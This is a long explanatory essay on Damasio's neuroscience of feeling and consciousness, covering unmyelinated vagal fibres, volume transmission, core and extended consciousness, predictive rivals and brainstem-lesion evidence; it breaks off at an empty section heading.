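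The man's hunger before lunch began when chemoreceptors in his liver, gut and brain responded to falling blood sugar. The brain's first responses, such as increasing saliva and gut movement, do not require a feeling. Damasio has suggested that feeling depends on how many nerve fibres are active at once. A slight disturbance activates few fibres and changes little. A larger one activates enough to set off automatic corrections, and a still larger one activates so many that the man also feels hungry and goes to find food. This explains when hunger would be useful, but not why he feels the activity of many fibres and not that of a few.

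Physiologists broadly agree on these routes but not on how much each stage contributes. Singer and Damasio regard the nucleus tractus solitarius as the first place where the brain represents the organism to itself. Berntson and Khalsa (2021), in *Neural Circuits of Interoception*, emphasise the cortex's role in recognising internal states. However, recognising a state may differ from feeling it, and patients with damage to the insula or the brainstem provide better evidence about feeling than a map of neural connections does.

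### Fibres with little insulation

Many nerve fibres are coated in *myelin*, a fatty insulation with small gaps in it. Pulses jump from gap to gap, so they travel fast. Well-insulated touch fibres conduct at about 14 to 60 metres per second, while the thin fibres that carry pain and temperature, which have little or no myelin, conduct at about 1 to 8. A signal travelling half a metre from the stomach to the brainstem would take half a second at the slowest of these speeds, but only a few hundredths of a second or less along a well-insulated fibre.

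Singer and Damasio write that about 80 per cent of the vagus nerve's fibres carry signals towards the brain, and that about 80 per cent of all its fibres have no myelin. According to the review *Current Approaches to Neuromodulation in Primary Headaches*, the often-cited range of 65 to 80 per cent for sensory fibres comes from cats. Human samples support the myelin figure. In *Human organ donor-derived vagus nerve biopsies allow for well-preserved ultrastructure* (2021), Havton and colleagues estimated that the nerve contains on average about 92,000 unmyelinated and 20,000 myelinated fibres in the neck (82 per cent unmyelinated), and about 80,000 and 3,000 in the abdomen (96 per cent). They had only seven samples from the neck and five from the abdomen, and the counts varied widely.

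These figures include fibres running in both directions, so they do not show what share of the sensory fibres lack myelin, which varies by organ. According to *Avoiding off-target effects in electrical stimulation of the cervical vagus nerve*, nearly all the sensory fibres from below the diaphragm are unmyelinated, but only about half of those from the airways and oesophagus are.

Damasio finds it puzzling that evolution left these fibres bare, since pain and hunger seem urgent. He suggests that myelin, besides taking energy to make, seals a fibre off from its surroundings, whereas a bare fibre can respond to chemicals along its whole length as well as at its tip. A nerve that samples the body's chemistry would therefore work better without myelin. Damasio has also mentioned a more mundane explanation, that myelin may save energy only in fibres above a certain thickness, and these fibres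 are thin.

The best evidence that unmyelinated (uninsulated) nerve fibres have a special connection with feeling comes from touch. Fast, myelinated fibres carry the details of what a person is touching, while slow, unmyelinated fibres in the skin carry the pleasantness of a gentle stroke. Lung signals fit this pattern less well. *A Review of Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Disease* lists myelinated fibres among those that respond when the lungs inflate and deflate, so myelinated fibres can also carry signals from inside the body. Damasio could answer that people do not feel those signals, but then he would need to show which fibres do carry the feeling of breathlessness.

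### Signals outside the synapse

Neurons usually communicate at *synapses*, narrow gaps where one cell releases a chemical and the next cell picks it up. In *volume transmission*, the chemical instead drifts through the fluid between cells and can act on any cell that has a receptor for it. According to *Non-synaptic transmission and the foundations of affect* (Carvalho and Damasio, 2019), a synaptic gap is about 12 to 20 nanometres wide, while dopamine can act 2,000 to 8,000 nanometres from where a neuron released it, and a hormone such as insulin travels from the abdomen to the brain. Synapses work within thousandths of a second, while volume transmission takes seconds, minutes or longer.

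In the vagus nerve, a single supporting cell wraps around several tightly packed bare fibres. Experimenters have found that serotonin, acetylcholine and the energy-carrying molecule ATP can act on these fibres or their cell bodies. Singer and Damasio suggest that such chemicals could raise a fibre's voltage slightly without making it fire. This rise could still travel along the fibre and change how much transmitter it releases at the far end, so the brain would receive a graded signal as well as pulses. Singer and Damasio note that few studies have identified the molecules involved.

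Volume transmission is well established in physiology, but it is common well outside the system for feeling. Carvalho and Damasio's own examples include the retina, the cerebellum and the hippocampus, a region important for memory. In some parts of the nervous system, 80 to 90 per cent of the sites that release acetylcholine, serotonin or noradrenaline do not form proper synapses. L-dopa, the standard drug for Parkinson's disease, also works through this kind of signalling to restore movement.

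Fibres may also influence one another electrically, through *ephaptic coupling*. Every pulse disturbs the electric field around its fibre, and where uninsulated fibres lie close together, this can make a neighbour more or less likely to fire. Singer and Damasio consider this plausible in interoceptive nerves because the anatomy is suitable, but say it still needs to be confirmed there. They cite demonstrations in the olfactory system and among cells of the cerebellum. Damasio classes smell as exteroception, so even a clear demonstration in the vagus nerve would not show that ephaptic coupling distinguishes the nerves involved in feeling from other nerves.

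Damasio's group tested one form of crosstalk between neurons directly in *A role for the P2Y1 receptor in nonsynaptic cross-depolarization* (Carvalho, Mulpuri and colleagues, 2019). They removed ganglia, which contain almost no synapses, from beside the spinal cords of rats, with the nerves attached, and kept the tissue alive in fluid. They inserted an electrode into one neuron and stimulated the nerve 100 times a second for ten seconds, at 85 per cent of the strength needed to make that neuron fire. Other neurons fired, and the voltage of the neuron with the electrode rose even though it did not fire. The average rise was 1.9 millivolts in neurons with myelinated fibres and 4.2 in those without. Two drugs that block the P2Y1 receptor, which responds to a breakdown product of ATP, weakened the effect in many of the myelinated neurons, but the more potent drug strengthened it in unmyelinated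 ones.

The experiment is good evidence that sensory neurons influence each other without synapses and that a chemical is partly responsible. But the crosstalk occurred in both kinds of neuron, so it does not distinguish nerves for feeling from nerves for touch. The experiment also did not test whether the crosstalk affects feeling, and Carvalho and colleagues wrote that its function remains "mysterious".

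### Neurons open to the blood

The last unusual feature is that several small brain regions lack a *blood–brain barrier*, the tight layer of cells lining the brain's blood vessels that keeps most substances in the blood away from neurons. One is the subfornical organ, which helped the thirsty walker save water. Another is the *area postrema*, next to the nucleus tractus solitarius. It responds to poisons in the blood and can set off vomiting.

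Carvalho and Damasio point out that ganglia outside the brain have similar openings. When experimenters injected a labelled protein into animals' veins, it leaked out around the cell bodies in the spinal ganglia but not around the nearby fibres. The cell bodies could therefore respond to changes in the blood before any signal reached the brain. This anatomy is well supported, but the spinal ganglia also contain neurons for touch and limb position, and the ganglion that serves the face lacks the barrier too. If contact with the blood helped to turn a signal into a feeling, it should also do so for touch signals, such as those produced by holding a pencil.

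### A feeling mind and a modern mind

Damasio's group argues that these features together mix body and nervous system in a way no other sense does. When the man looks at his plate, light from it reaches his eyes, but the plate stays outside him. The nerves of his stomach, by contrast, run through the organ whose state they signal. Chemicals from the surrounding tissue act on them, and signals from the brain change the stomach in return. Singer and Damasio say that body and nervous system "comingle", and that a homeostatic feeling is therefore partly made of the body itself, while sight produces only a sketch of its object. In his 2021 book, as Lundh quotes it, Damasio called feelings "at once mental and physical".

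Damasio and Damasio regard comingling as the main feature responsible for homeostatic feelings. They add that the whole nervous system lies inside the body, which allows a two-way exchange between them. After an injury, for example, the nervous system can produce pain and also release chemicals that reduce it, but it cannot similarly alter a tree that someone is looking at.

Singer and Damasio conclude that people have two kinds of mind, which work together. They compare signalling in one to an analogue device and signalling in the other to a digital device. An analogue signal can take any value in a range, like the level of mercury in a thermometer, while a digital signal has separate values, such as on and off.

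| | Feeling mind | Modern mind |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Hunger, thirst, pain, well-being | Sights, sounds, awareness of movement, reasoning, language |
| Typical fibres | Little or no myelin | Well insulated |
| Typical signals | Graded and continuous, partly outside synapses | All-or-nothing pulses that pass between cells at synapses |
| Typical speed | Seconds or longer | Thousandths of a second |
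| Contact with the blood | Direct in some regions | Sealed off by the blood–brain barrier |

Singer and Damasio use "modern" in an evolutionary sense, since they believe that fast digital signalling developed later, from the analogue kind. The contrast holds only on average. Vagal fibres also send all-or-nothing pulses, and Singer and Damasio accept that some neurons use both kinds of signal. Insulated fibres can convey a smoothly varying quantity by changing their firing rate. The light-sensitive cells in the eye respond with graded voltages and no pulses, so sight, which belongs to the modern mind, begins with analogue signals.

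### Does the wiring explain the feeling?

Damasio's claims about this physiology have grown bolder. He used to say that feelings require body maps and other conditions, such as wakefulness and signal strength, which researchers had not fully identified. In *Interoception and the origin of feelings* (2021), Carvalho and Damasio proposed that the unusual physiology "plausibly" explains the qualitative and subjective side of feelings, "thus accounting for their conscious nature".

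The physiology helps explain why feelings seem to be about oneself. Signals from the stomach concern the organism that receives them, and they arrive continuously, whereas sights and sounds come and go. This is a good reason to expect a continuous background representation of one's own body, but a weaker reason to expect that this representation is felt.

Bodily regulation that people do not feel is the hardest case for the argument. The subfornical organ is in direct contact with the blood, yet the walker felt nothing when it acted on her kidneys. Nerves in the blood vessels also respond to pressure all day without producing a feeling of blood pressure. Body and nervous system mix in these cases as much as they do in hunger, so mixing cannot be enough to produce a feeling. Something else has to determine which signals a person feels, and the proposals about myelin and volume transmission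 do not identify it.

Singer and Damasio answer that feelings have to be "spontaneously known" because otherwise they could not guide behaviour. But an unfelt signal might also send an animal to water. Even if feeling guides behaviour better, its usefulness explains why evolution kept it, not how nerve fibres produce it. The review *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human* observes that Joseph LeDoux's book of that name describes, without mentioning feelings, much the same signals between organs and brain as Damasio does. A person could accept all of the physiology and still side with LeDoux, even setting aside the wider doubt about whether any physiology can explain experience.

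The as-if body loop is also a problem for comingling. If the brain can produce the feeling of a tight stomach while the stomach stays relaxed, that feeling does not need nerve and stomach to mix at that moment. Damasio could reply that the loop imitates states that earlier mixing made possible, or that the loop applies only to the feelings of emotions and not to thirst or hunger. Either reply would limit what comingling explains. Electrical stimulation of the brainstem can also cause emotions and their accompanying feelings, but this is less of a problem for him because the nuclei involved have little myelin and some of the mixing might happen there.

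### Feelings as the brain's best guesses

A rival account gives the wiring a much smaller role. Its best-known supporters, the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, hold that the brain uses past experience to predict the signals from the heart, stomach and blood, then compares the prediction with the signals that arrive. The difference is a prediction error, like the one in the equations for the card game. The brain can reduce the error by changing its prediction, or by changing the body to match the prediction, for instance by raising the heart rate. In their view, a feeling is the brain's resulting best guess about the state of the body.

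A simple formula shows how expectation could alter a feeling while the body stays the same:

best guess = prediction + k × (signal − prediction)

The number k, between 0 and 1, is large when the signal from the body is reliable compared with the prediction. Suppose the man believes he ate an enormous lunch and his brain predicts a fullness of 8 out of 10, while the signal from his stomach corresponds to 4. If the signal is vague and k is 0.25, the best guess is 7 and he feels very full. If the signal is clear and k is 0.75, the best guess is 5, even though his stomach has stretched by the same amount.

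Barrett applies the idea to emotions. A churning stomach might be felt as hunger outside a bakery and as anxiety outside an exam room, depending on which learned concept best explains it. She denies that each emotion has a fixed bodily pattern, whereas Damasio treats primary emotions such as fear as largely innate. *On the Origin of Interoception* (Ceunen, Vlaeyen and Van Diest, 2016) is closer to Seth and Barrett, since it describes interoception, in its broadest sense, as primarily a product of the central nervous system.

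Seth, like Damasio, thinks that the experience of being a self is rooted in keeping the body alive. Damasio also accepts that the brain can alter the body states it maps, so showing that expectations change feelings would not decide between the accounts. Thirst, for example, fades well before most of the water a person drinks has reached the blood. Seth and Barrett can say that the brain predicts the water's arrival, while Damasio can say that nerves in the mouth, throat and stomach have already signalled the drink.

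A better test would keep the body's signals constant, change only what people expect, and record activity in both the brainstem and the insula. If the feeling changed while the brainstem maps stayed the same, it would depend on more than those maps, as Seth and Barrett would expect. If the feeling changed only when the brainstem maps did, the result would fit Damasio's theory better, but predictions from the cortex might have altered the brainstem first. Researchers would need to know whether the cortex or the brainstem changed first, and current brain scans are poorly suited to measuring such small, deep structures as the brainstem's quickly enough.

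Comingling needs its own test. Experimenters could block the receptors that let stray chemicals act on vagal fibres, leave the ordinary pulses intact, and ask people whether their nausea or fullness had changed. Damasio's account implies that the feeling should fade or lose its character. The predictive account implies that the feeling should change only as far as the brain had lost information about the stomach, and that a device supplying the same information through ordinary synapses should restore it.

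## Core and extended consciousness

A feeling requires a self that feels it. In his 1996 paper on the somatic marker hypothesis, Damasio assumed "an operative self and consciousness" and said he would not discuss the basis of either. He took up the question because his work on emotion had stalled. In *O mistério da consciência* (Damásio, 2015), the Brazilian edition of *The Feeling of What Happens*, he recalls that he understood fairly well how the brain triggers an emotion and how the resulting changes in the body reach the brain regions that map them, but not how the organism came to know that any of this was happening to it.

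Damasio divided the problem of consciousness into two. The first is how patterns of nerve activity become mental images, including simple qualities such as the blue of the sky. He called this the "movie in the brain" problem and expected neurobiology to solve it one day. The second is how the brain also produces a sense that the movie has an owner who is watching it. Damasio wanted to explain this sense without the old idea of a little person watching inside the head, whose own consciousness would also need explaining. His 1999 theory deals almost entirely with this second problem.

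### Hearing a door open

A woman is reading in an armchair when she hears her front door open. Before the sound, her brain is already mapping her heartbeat, her blood chemistry and the angle of her neck. Damasio calls these constantly updated maps the *protoself*, and she is not conscious of them. Mosca (2000), in *A Review Essay on Antonio Damasio's The Feeling of What Happens*, places them mainly in the brainstem, the hypothalamus, the insula and nearby cortex. Damasio thinks the body makes a good basis for a self because a person has only one, and because its internal conditions have to stay within narrow limits while sights and sounds keep changing.

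Then the latch clicks, and her auditory cortex maps the sound. Damasio would call the sound an "object", his word for anything the brain can map, including a melody, a toothache or a memory. She lifts her head at once, her eyes refocus from the page to the hallway, and her heart rate may change. Damasio holds that no perception is completely neutral, since the body always adjusts to what it perceives, if only by moving the eye muscles. The protoself registers these adjustments and so changes slightly.

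So far her brain has two *first-order* maps, one of the sound and one of her body. The decisive step is a *second-order* map, which relates the two by representing that her body was in one state, the sound arrived, and her body is now in another. Damasio describes this as an account without words. Her knowing that she hears the door consists in having this account, so nobody inside her has to read it.

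| Step | What happens in her brain | Is she conscious of the sound? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The protoself maps her body as she reads | The door has not opened yet |
| 2 | Her auditory cortex maps the click of the latch | No |
| 3 | Her body reacts, and the protoself changes | No |
| 4 | A second-order map relates the sound to the change in the protoself | Yes, as "I am hearing this" |

The result is a pulse of *core consciousness*, the sense of self in the present moment. She has the thought "I am hearing this" without needing to put it into words. Damasio describes her presence in the experience as the feeling of "what happens when your being is modified by the acts of ...", which gave the book its title. In his account, the second-order map also strengthens the image of the sound, so that it stands out from everything else she perceives.

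In Damasio's account, each new object, such as the sound of footsteps in the hall or keys dropping on a table, starts a new pulse of core consciousness. He writes that the core self is "ceaselessly re-created for each and every object with which the brain interacts" (quoted in Thomas Metzinger's 1999 Scientific American review of *The Feeling of What Happens*). Some object is almost always present, either in the room or in memory, so a person has the impression of one continuous self.

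Damasio proposed that several brain regions together produce the second-order map, chiefly the cingulate cortex on the inner surface of each hemisphere, the thalamus, and the superior colliculi, small bumps on the back of the brainstem that help direct the gaze. He left out the prefrontal cortex. Mosca objects that the cingulate cortex also receives signals directly from the body and takes part in emotion, so it seems to belong to the first level as well as the second. So if a patient with cingulate damage loses consciousness, nobody can tell whether the cause is the loss of second-order maps or of something more basic.

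Mosca also asks how many levels the theory needs. Damasio wrote that we are conscious of the core self but not of the protoself, and Mosca asks who "we" refers to. If knowing about the core self takes a further map, knowing about that map may take another. Damasio could reply that the pulse of core consciousness is already the knowing and that nothing further has to observe it. But he also distinguished having a feeling from knowing it and from reflecting on it, and Mosca concludes that the theory needs a third level, which Damasio neither acknowledged nor located in the brain.

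### Half past eleven

With core consciousness alone, the woman would hear a sound and sense that she was the one hearing it, but little more. But she also knows that it is half past eleven, that her son promised to be home by ten, and that they argued about this last week, and she expects to argue again tomorrow. Damasio calls this wider awareness *extended consciousness*, and the self that appears in it the *autobiographical self*.

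Extended consciousness depends on two kinds of memory. Long-term memory holds records of fairly stable facts about her, such as her name, family, likes and dislikes, and the main events of her life. Damasio treats a reactivated record as one more object, which changes the protoself and produces its own pulse of core consciousness, just as the latch did. Working memory then holds many of these memories together with the sound, long enough for her to connect them. Extended consciousness therefore uses the same mechanism as core consciousness, applied to many more objects at once. According to Mosca, it needs the higher-order cortex of the temporal and frontal lobes, but core consciousness does not.

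In Damasio's 1999 account, fear and calm need only core consciousness, but embarrassment, guilt and pride seem to need extended consciousness. The woman could be startled by the latch without knowing anything about her past, but she has to remember last week's argument to feel guilty about it.

### The man who drank his coffee

If extended consciousness depends on core consciousness, an illness might remove extended consciousness and spare core consciousness, but it should never do the reverse. Damasio looked for both kinds of loss in his patients.

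His cases of amnesia fit the first prediction. Time's article on the 1999 book describes a woman who at 30, soon after the birth of her second child, began to have epileptic seizures that would not stop. They damaged her hippocampus. Afterwards she could not remember putting clothes in the washing machine or giving her children permission to visit friends. For six years she had lived in the present, unable to form new memories or picture the future. Damasio regarded her core consciousness as intact. He concluded the same about patients with damage to the brain's language areas, who remain conscious but have difficulty telling others that they are.

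*The Feeling of What Happens* also discusses briefer and narrower losses of extended consciousness. In transient global amnesia, an otherwise healthy person stops forming new memories for several hours and may ask the same question again and again. In anosognosia, a patient who is paralysed on one side does not know it, even after doctors have told him.

The amnesic patients are good evidence that a person can be conscious of the present without forming lasting memories of it. They do not show that core consciousness needs no memory at all, because people with hippocampal damage can usually still keep something in mind for several seconds. Such damage also tends to spare older memories, including a person's name and childhood, so the young mother's autobiographical self was probably reduced but not lost.

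The case that first made Damasio think about the self concerns the second prediction. As a medical student in Lisbon, he was talking to a man who stopped mid-sentence. The man's face went pale, his mouth stayed open, and his eyes fixed on the wall. After a few seconds he smacked his lips, drank from a cup of coffee, and touched a vase of flowers. He did not answer when Damasio spoke to him. He then stood up and walked slowly to the door. When Damasio called him again, he stopped, looked puzzled, and said "Yes?"

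Damasio calls this an absence seizure followed by an *automatism*, a stretch of organised behaviour that the person does not seem to control or know about. The man was awake, he could find his way around the room, and he must have perceived the cup in some sense, or he could not have picked it up. In Damasio's interpretation, he still had images of the objects around him but had lost the sense that the images were his. He had lost core consciousness, and with it his awareness of his past and future.

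| State | Awake | Attention and purposeful behaviour | Core consciousness | Extended consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamless sleep or deep anaesthesia | No | None | No | No |
| Absence seizure | Yes | Hardly any | No | No |
| Automatism after a seizure | Yes | Some | No | No |
| Severe amnesia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Greatly reduced |
| Ordinary waking life | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pattern in the table agrees with the theory, but the third row depends on how one reads the man's behaviour. Perhaps he experienced the taste of the coffee but neither answered nor remembered it afterwards. An observer would see the same blank face whether or not he experienced it. Bayne (2011), in *The presence of consciousness in absence seizures*, argues that these seizures can help to show which kinds of behaviour need consciousness, and how a person's overall state of consciousness relates to its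 particular contents. Both questions are open in this case. Damasio infers that the man had images without a self. A sceptic could infer that he had neither, and that his brain guided his hand to the cup without any images.

The diagnosis is uncertain as well. According to *What Does Epilepsy Tell Us About the Neural Correlates of Consciousness?*, people in an absence seizure typically stare for two to ten seconds and hardly move, apart from their eyes and eyelids. Smacking the lips, handling objects and wandering about are more typical of seizures that begin in the temporal lobe, which impair consciousness in a different way. A different diagnosis would not change what Damasio saw, but it would affect his conclusions about anatomy, because he cited absence seizures as evidence for the importance of the thalamus and the cingulate cortex.

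Damasio gave particular weight to the man's blank face. Patients in such states show no emotion, and he called the absence of emotion "a reliable correlate of defective core consciousness". Mosca finds this hard to reconcile with ordinary life, in which people can scream with rage without being aware of doing so. In the same book, Damasio also held that the basic mechanisms of emotion do not require consciousness. He explained the correlation by proposing that emotion and core consciousness depend partly on the same brain regions, so that one injury impairs both. If that is right, the blank face indicates where the damage lies but does not show that emotion and consciousness need each other.

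Damasio's patient L raises a similar problem of interpretation. A fairly small stroke damaged her cingulate cortex, and for six months she lay still and silent although she seemed physically able to move. When she recovered, she told Damasio that she had felt no desire to speak or act. He concluded that she had hardly had a mind during those months, rather than a mind trapped in a motionless body. But she may have been remembering a very empty experience, or guessing afterwards what those months must have been like. Her case is good evidence that cingulate damage can remove the urge to do anything, but weaker evidence that it removes core consciousness.

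### A self with nothing to look at

In the 1999 theory, a self appears only when an object changes the protoself. But if the woman puts her book down and sits in a dark, silent house, thinking of nothing in particular, she still has a sense of being there. Damasio could have said that some body state or stray thought was the object, but in *Self Comes to Mind* (2010) he made a larger change and placed feelings in the protoself itself.

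These are the primordial feelings, which, according to *The self and conscious experience*, a later paper on theories of the self, do not depend on any object. The core self still arises when an object alters the protoself, but the protoself is now felt before the object alters it. When the door opens, the woman's brain connects the sound with a feeling that was already there, so it does not have to create a feeling self from unfelt maps.

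In the same book, Damasio described the self as something the brain adds to a mind that already exists. According to John Searle's review in The New York Review of Books, the brain first makes maps, which make up a mind that is still unconscious. By mapping the body, the brain then creates the main component of a self, and consciousness results when the self and the mind come together. The man with the coffee cup would be an example of the stage before the self and the mind combine.

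The 2010 revision removed one difficulty but made the word "protoself" harder to use. In 1999 the word meant something wholly unconscious on which consciousness was built, but from 2010 it included experiences, so the theory's starting point contained part of what the theory was meant to explain.

### Feelings that are conscious already

In *Feeling and Knowing* (2021), Damasio withdrew the term "extended consciousness". Lundh quotes him as writing that he "should have talked, all along, about Extended Mind". When the woman thinks about her son and the argument, the number of images in her mind grows, but each image becomes conscious in the same way, whether there is one or a million. This is mostly a change of wording, since the 1999 theory already used one mechanism for both layers, but it discourages the idea that someone with a richer memory is *more* conscious. In a 2022 conversation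 with Anil Seth, published in Nautilus as *What's So Hard About Understanding Consciousness?*, Damasio agreed that talk of higher levels of consciousness causes confusion.

The more important change is that Damasio now thinks homeostatic feelings make images conscious. Damasio and Damasio (2024) call these feelings the "inaugural" events of consciousness. According to Closer to Truth's *Damasio’s Homeostatic Feelings and Emergence of Consciousness*, such a feeling conveys that life is going on inside one particular body and whether it is going well or badly. Damasio told Seth that this lets him refer his perceptions and ideas to his own organism and "locates" his mind in his body.

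In the 2024 version, the consciousness of humans and other complex animals requires three processes. The first is feeling. As the woman reads, she feels comfortable, a little tired and slightly hungry. The second is making images of her surroundings, such as the lamp, the page and the click of the latch, from where she sits. The third combines the two, so that the images belong to the organism that is tired and hungry. Damasio and Damasio call the result a *subjective perspective*, in which the subject is the felt organism. They think the self probably began this way. Memory, reasoning and language build on it.

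Damasio and Damasio are less clear about whether the first process is enough by itself. In their shorter statement for a general audience, they wrote that pain or pleasure provides a person with consciousness "directly", and Closer to Truth reports Damasio's view that consciousness emerged when homeostatic feelings first arose. Yet the 2024 paper describes human consciousness as the product of a combination. The most natural way to reconcile these statements is to treat a feeling as already a simple conscious experience, and to suppose that combining it with images gives the organism a point of view on the world as well as on itself. On this reading, an animal that felt thirst but could not see, hear, touch or smell would be conscious, though of very little.

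| | 1999 | 2010 | 2021 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest conscious event | A pulse of core consciousness, when an object changes the protoself | A primordial feeling, which needs no object | A homeostatic feeling |
| How a feeling becomes known | Through a second map | Primordial feelings are experiences from the start | Feelings are conscious by themselves |
| What makes the sound of the door hers | A second map relates it to her changing body | It changes a protoself that she already feels | It combines with the feelings of one organism |
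| What memory adds | Extended consciousness | Consciousness of larger scope | A larger mind, conscious in the same way |

### What became of the second map

In Damasio's 1999 theory, the second map made a person aware of an unnoticed hunger. In his current theory, hunger is conscious without a higher map, which answers Mosca's complaint about the levels, at least for feelings. But the theory now has to explain why hunger is conscious by the mixing of body and nervous system alone.

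The change creates a new problem for sounds and sights. The second map represented the *relation* between the latch and the woman's body. Damasio and Damasio (2024) do not mention this map. They say that feelings and images combine, and in the shorter statement that feelings "illuminate" the other contents of the mind. This metaphor does not explain which images a feeling will illuminate. While the woman sits feeling tired and comfortable, her brain is also tracking the position of her feet and the hum of the refrigerator, and she may be conscious of neither. The same feelings accompany all these signals, so their presence cannot distinguish the conscious ones. Damasio could keep the second map for images of the outside world and drop it only for feelings, which seems better.

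Lundh similarly doubts whether homeostatic feelings are enough for a person to know that her body is hers, because people experience their bodies in two ways. She *is* a body, which she feels from within, and she also *has* a body, which she can see in a mirror and judge like any other object. Hunger does not help her recognize herself in a group photograph. Lundh suggests that consciousness in general may need both a feeling and a perspective, including a perspective on the feelings themselves. This would restore something like Damasio's 1999 distinction between having a feeling and knowing it.

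Damasio's emphasis on ownership also separates him from theories that explain consciousness by the integration of information, such as Giulio Tononi's. In Damasio's view, connecting the latch with the footsteps, the hour and last week's argument would give the woman a fuller mind but would not make that mind hers. He also does not think the brain has to predict anything for consciousness to arise. He told Seth that a creature with access to information from its own interior would be conscious, "prediction or no prediction". Seth replied that predictions produce the contents of experience, and that experiments will have to settle whether a simpler exchange between brain and body would be enough.

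Damasio's later theory also changes the explanation of the seizure. In the 1999 account, the man in the grey room lacked second-order maps. If homeostatic feelings supply the self, either he stopped having them or they did not connect to the cup and the vase. The second possibility is worth considering because he was awake and on his feet, so his brainstem was working at least partly. In the later theory, feelings are conscious in themselves, so he might have felt warm, tired or unwell throughout without knowing that there was a cup in his hand. Damasio's original description of him as physically there but personally absent would then be too strong. Such patients cannot answer questions during a seizure, so a test would need a sign of feeling that does not rely on speech, and a blank face does not reliably show that feeling is absent.

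### The 2026 book

*Natural Intelligence & the Logic of Consciousness* keeps the structure of the preceding papers. Its main addition is a wider role for the self that feelings create. Feelings such as heat, hunger and malaise mark the limits of a continuous self, and perception, emotion, reflection and imagination then develop within those limits. Damasio suggests that both homeostatic and emotional feelings may be "the core of our beings". Cooperman reports that Damasio told Publishers Weekly he had finally had "the guts" to say how consciousness came about.

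Damasio also defines intelligence as the efficiency with which people pair feelings with thoughts and memories, so it depends on more than reasoning power. This definition recalls Elliot, who had plenty of thoughts and memories but could not connect them with feelings. Damasio argues that language models such as ChatGPT cannot have feelings like these because they have no body to keep alive, but he does not rule out that a machine could develop some other sense of itself.

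### Markers and the conscious self

The two theories share most of their mechanisms. Both begin with maps of the body, and in both an object or a thought matters to a person because it changes those maps. The theory of consciousness adds an account of the person who notices a marker, which the 1996 paper left out. A covert marker requires neither core nor extended consciousness. Core consciousness was enough for the shopkeeper to feel her stomach tighten at the thought of the boatyard, but she needed extended consciousness to remember the failed restaurant and picture herself bankrupt in two years.

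Elliot was fully conscious and remembered his past clearly, although he had lost much of his emotional life. This is consistent with Damasio leaving the prefrontal cortex out of core consciousness, and with his later basing consciousness on feelings such as hunger and pain, which come before the emotions that Elliot lacked.

The theories fit together less well on attention. In the 1996 paper, an ignored body state can become a feeling only once the person attends to it. If feelings are "spontaneously conscious", as Damasio now says, attention cannot be what produces them. The shopkeeper who does not notice her tight stomach while she serves a customer would then have an emotion but no feeling, and Damasio would need to explain what happens in her brain, other than attention, when the customer leaves and she begins to feel it.

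## What brain damage shows about where feeling arises

In Damasio's theory, the upper brainstem keeps a person awake and also produces simple feelings such as thirst and pain before the cortex adds anything. *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* (Cottier, 2026) reports that virtually all neuroscientists think a healthy person's consciousness depends on constant exchange between the cortex and the structures beneath it. They disagree about whether the lower structures only supply power to a cortex that produces every experience, or can sustain a basic kind of consciousness by themselves.

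Most of the evidence comes from brain damage and is easy to misread. If people lose consciousness whenever a region stops working, that region is *necessary* for consciousness, but it may not be the *source*, meaning the place whose own activity produces the experience. It may instead supply something the source needs, as a fuse box supplies power to a film projector.

The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker set out four ways in which the brainstem and cortex might divide the work of producing consciousness. The last column of the table, based on his *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), shows what each implies for a person without a cortex.

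| What produces experience | What the brainstem does | Without a cortex |
|---|---|---|
| The cortex, through its own connections | Activates the cortex | No experience |
| The cortex, with the help of a relay such as the thalamus | Activates the cortex | No experience |
| The brainstem and cortex together | Activates the cortex and supplies an essential part of consciousness | No experience |
| The brainstem alone, for the simplest experiences | Activates the cortex and produces basic experience | Basic experience remains |

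According to all four theories, the cortex needs activation from the brainstem to work normally, so they all predict that brainstem damage can cause a coma. Such comas therefore can't help us decide between the theories, but studying a person with a working brainstem and no cortex could.

### Strokes in the brainstem

In the late 1940s Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun found that stimulating certain groups of cells in an animal's brainstem activated the whole cortex, and that destroying them could leave the animal drowsy or comatose. Parvizi and Damasio (2001), in *Consciousness and the brainstem*, accepted this but thought that activating the cortex was only part of what these cells do. They argued that nuclei in the same region are the basic body-sensing structures that core consciousness requires, and that the brainstem activates the cortex as part of regulating the organism's life.

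Parvizi and Damasio (2003) then looked for the nuclei that matter most. In *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, they examined the scans of 47 people who had had a brainstem stroke and copied the outline of each injury onto images of one reference brainstem. The important part was the *tegmentum*, which lies behind the thick bundles of fibres that carry commands for movement. Of the 38 patients who had not been in a coma, 29 had no damage to the tegmentum and nine had a very small injury on one side of it. Of the nine who had been in a coma, seven had damage on both sides of it.

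The comatose patients' injuries overlapped most in the upper part of the pons, the middle section of the brainstem. This area contains the parabrachial nucleus, which receives signals from the body, and the locus coeruleus and upper raphe nuclei, which send noradrenaline and serotonin to much of the brain. Four of the nine developed a high temperature without infection and died, so the damage had apparently disrupted body regulation as well as wakefulness.

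Patients with locked-in syndrome show how much the exact location of the damage matters. Their strokes typically destroy the front of the pons, including the fibres that control movement, but spare the tegmentum. They cannot speak or move their limbs, but they can think and reason, and some communicate by blinking.

Neuroscience News' *Insight Into the 'Seat of Human Consciousness'* describes how Michael Fox's laboratory in Boston later compared 12 brainstem injuries that caused a coma with 24 that did not. The comatose patients were much more likely to have damage in one small area of the tegmentum, which the review *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* places in or near the inner part of the parabrachial nucleus. In healthy people, activity there was linked to activity in the front of the insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex. The connection between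 those two cortical regions was weaker than normal in patients with disorders of consciousness.

The critical area includes one of the brainstem's main maps of the body, which fits Damasio's theory. But the same area also keeps the cortex awake. According to the wakefulness review, a cortex cut off from its inputs produces slow waves like those of sleep, so losing this area would end consciousness even if every feeling arose in the cortex.

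In *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula, Anterior Cingulate* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012), Damasio's group distinguishes the nuclei behind primordial feelings (the nucleus tractus solitarius, the parabrachial nucleus and the periaqueductal gray) from those that traditionally explain wakefulness. Strokes rarely damage one set without the other, because the parabrachial nucleus lies beside the locus coeruleus, one of the wakefulness nuclei. The coma cases also provide little evidence about the other two nuclei behind feeling. The nucleus tractus solitarius is well below the area critical for coma, and four of the nine comatose patients had damage only in the pons, which would have spared most or all of the periaqueductal gray in the midbrain above it.

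### Patients without an insula

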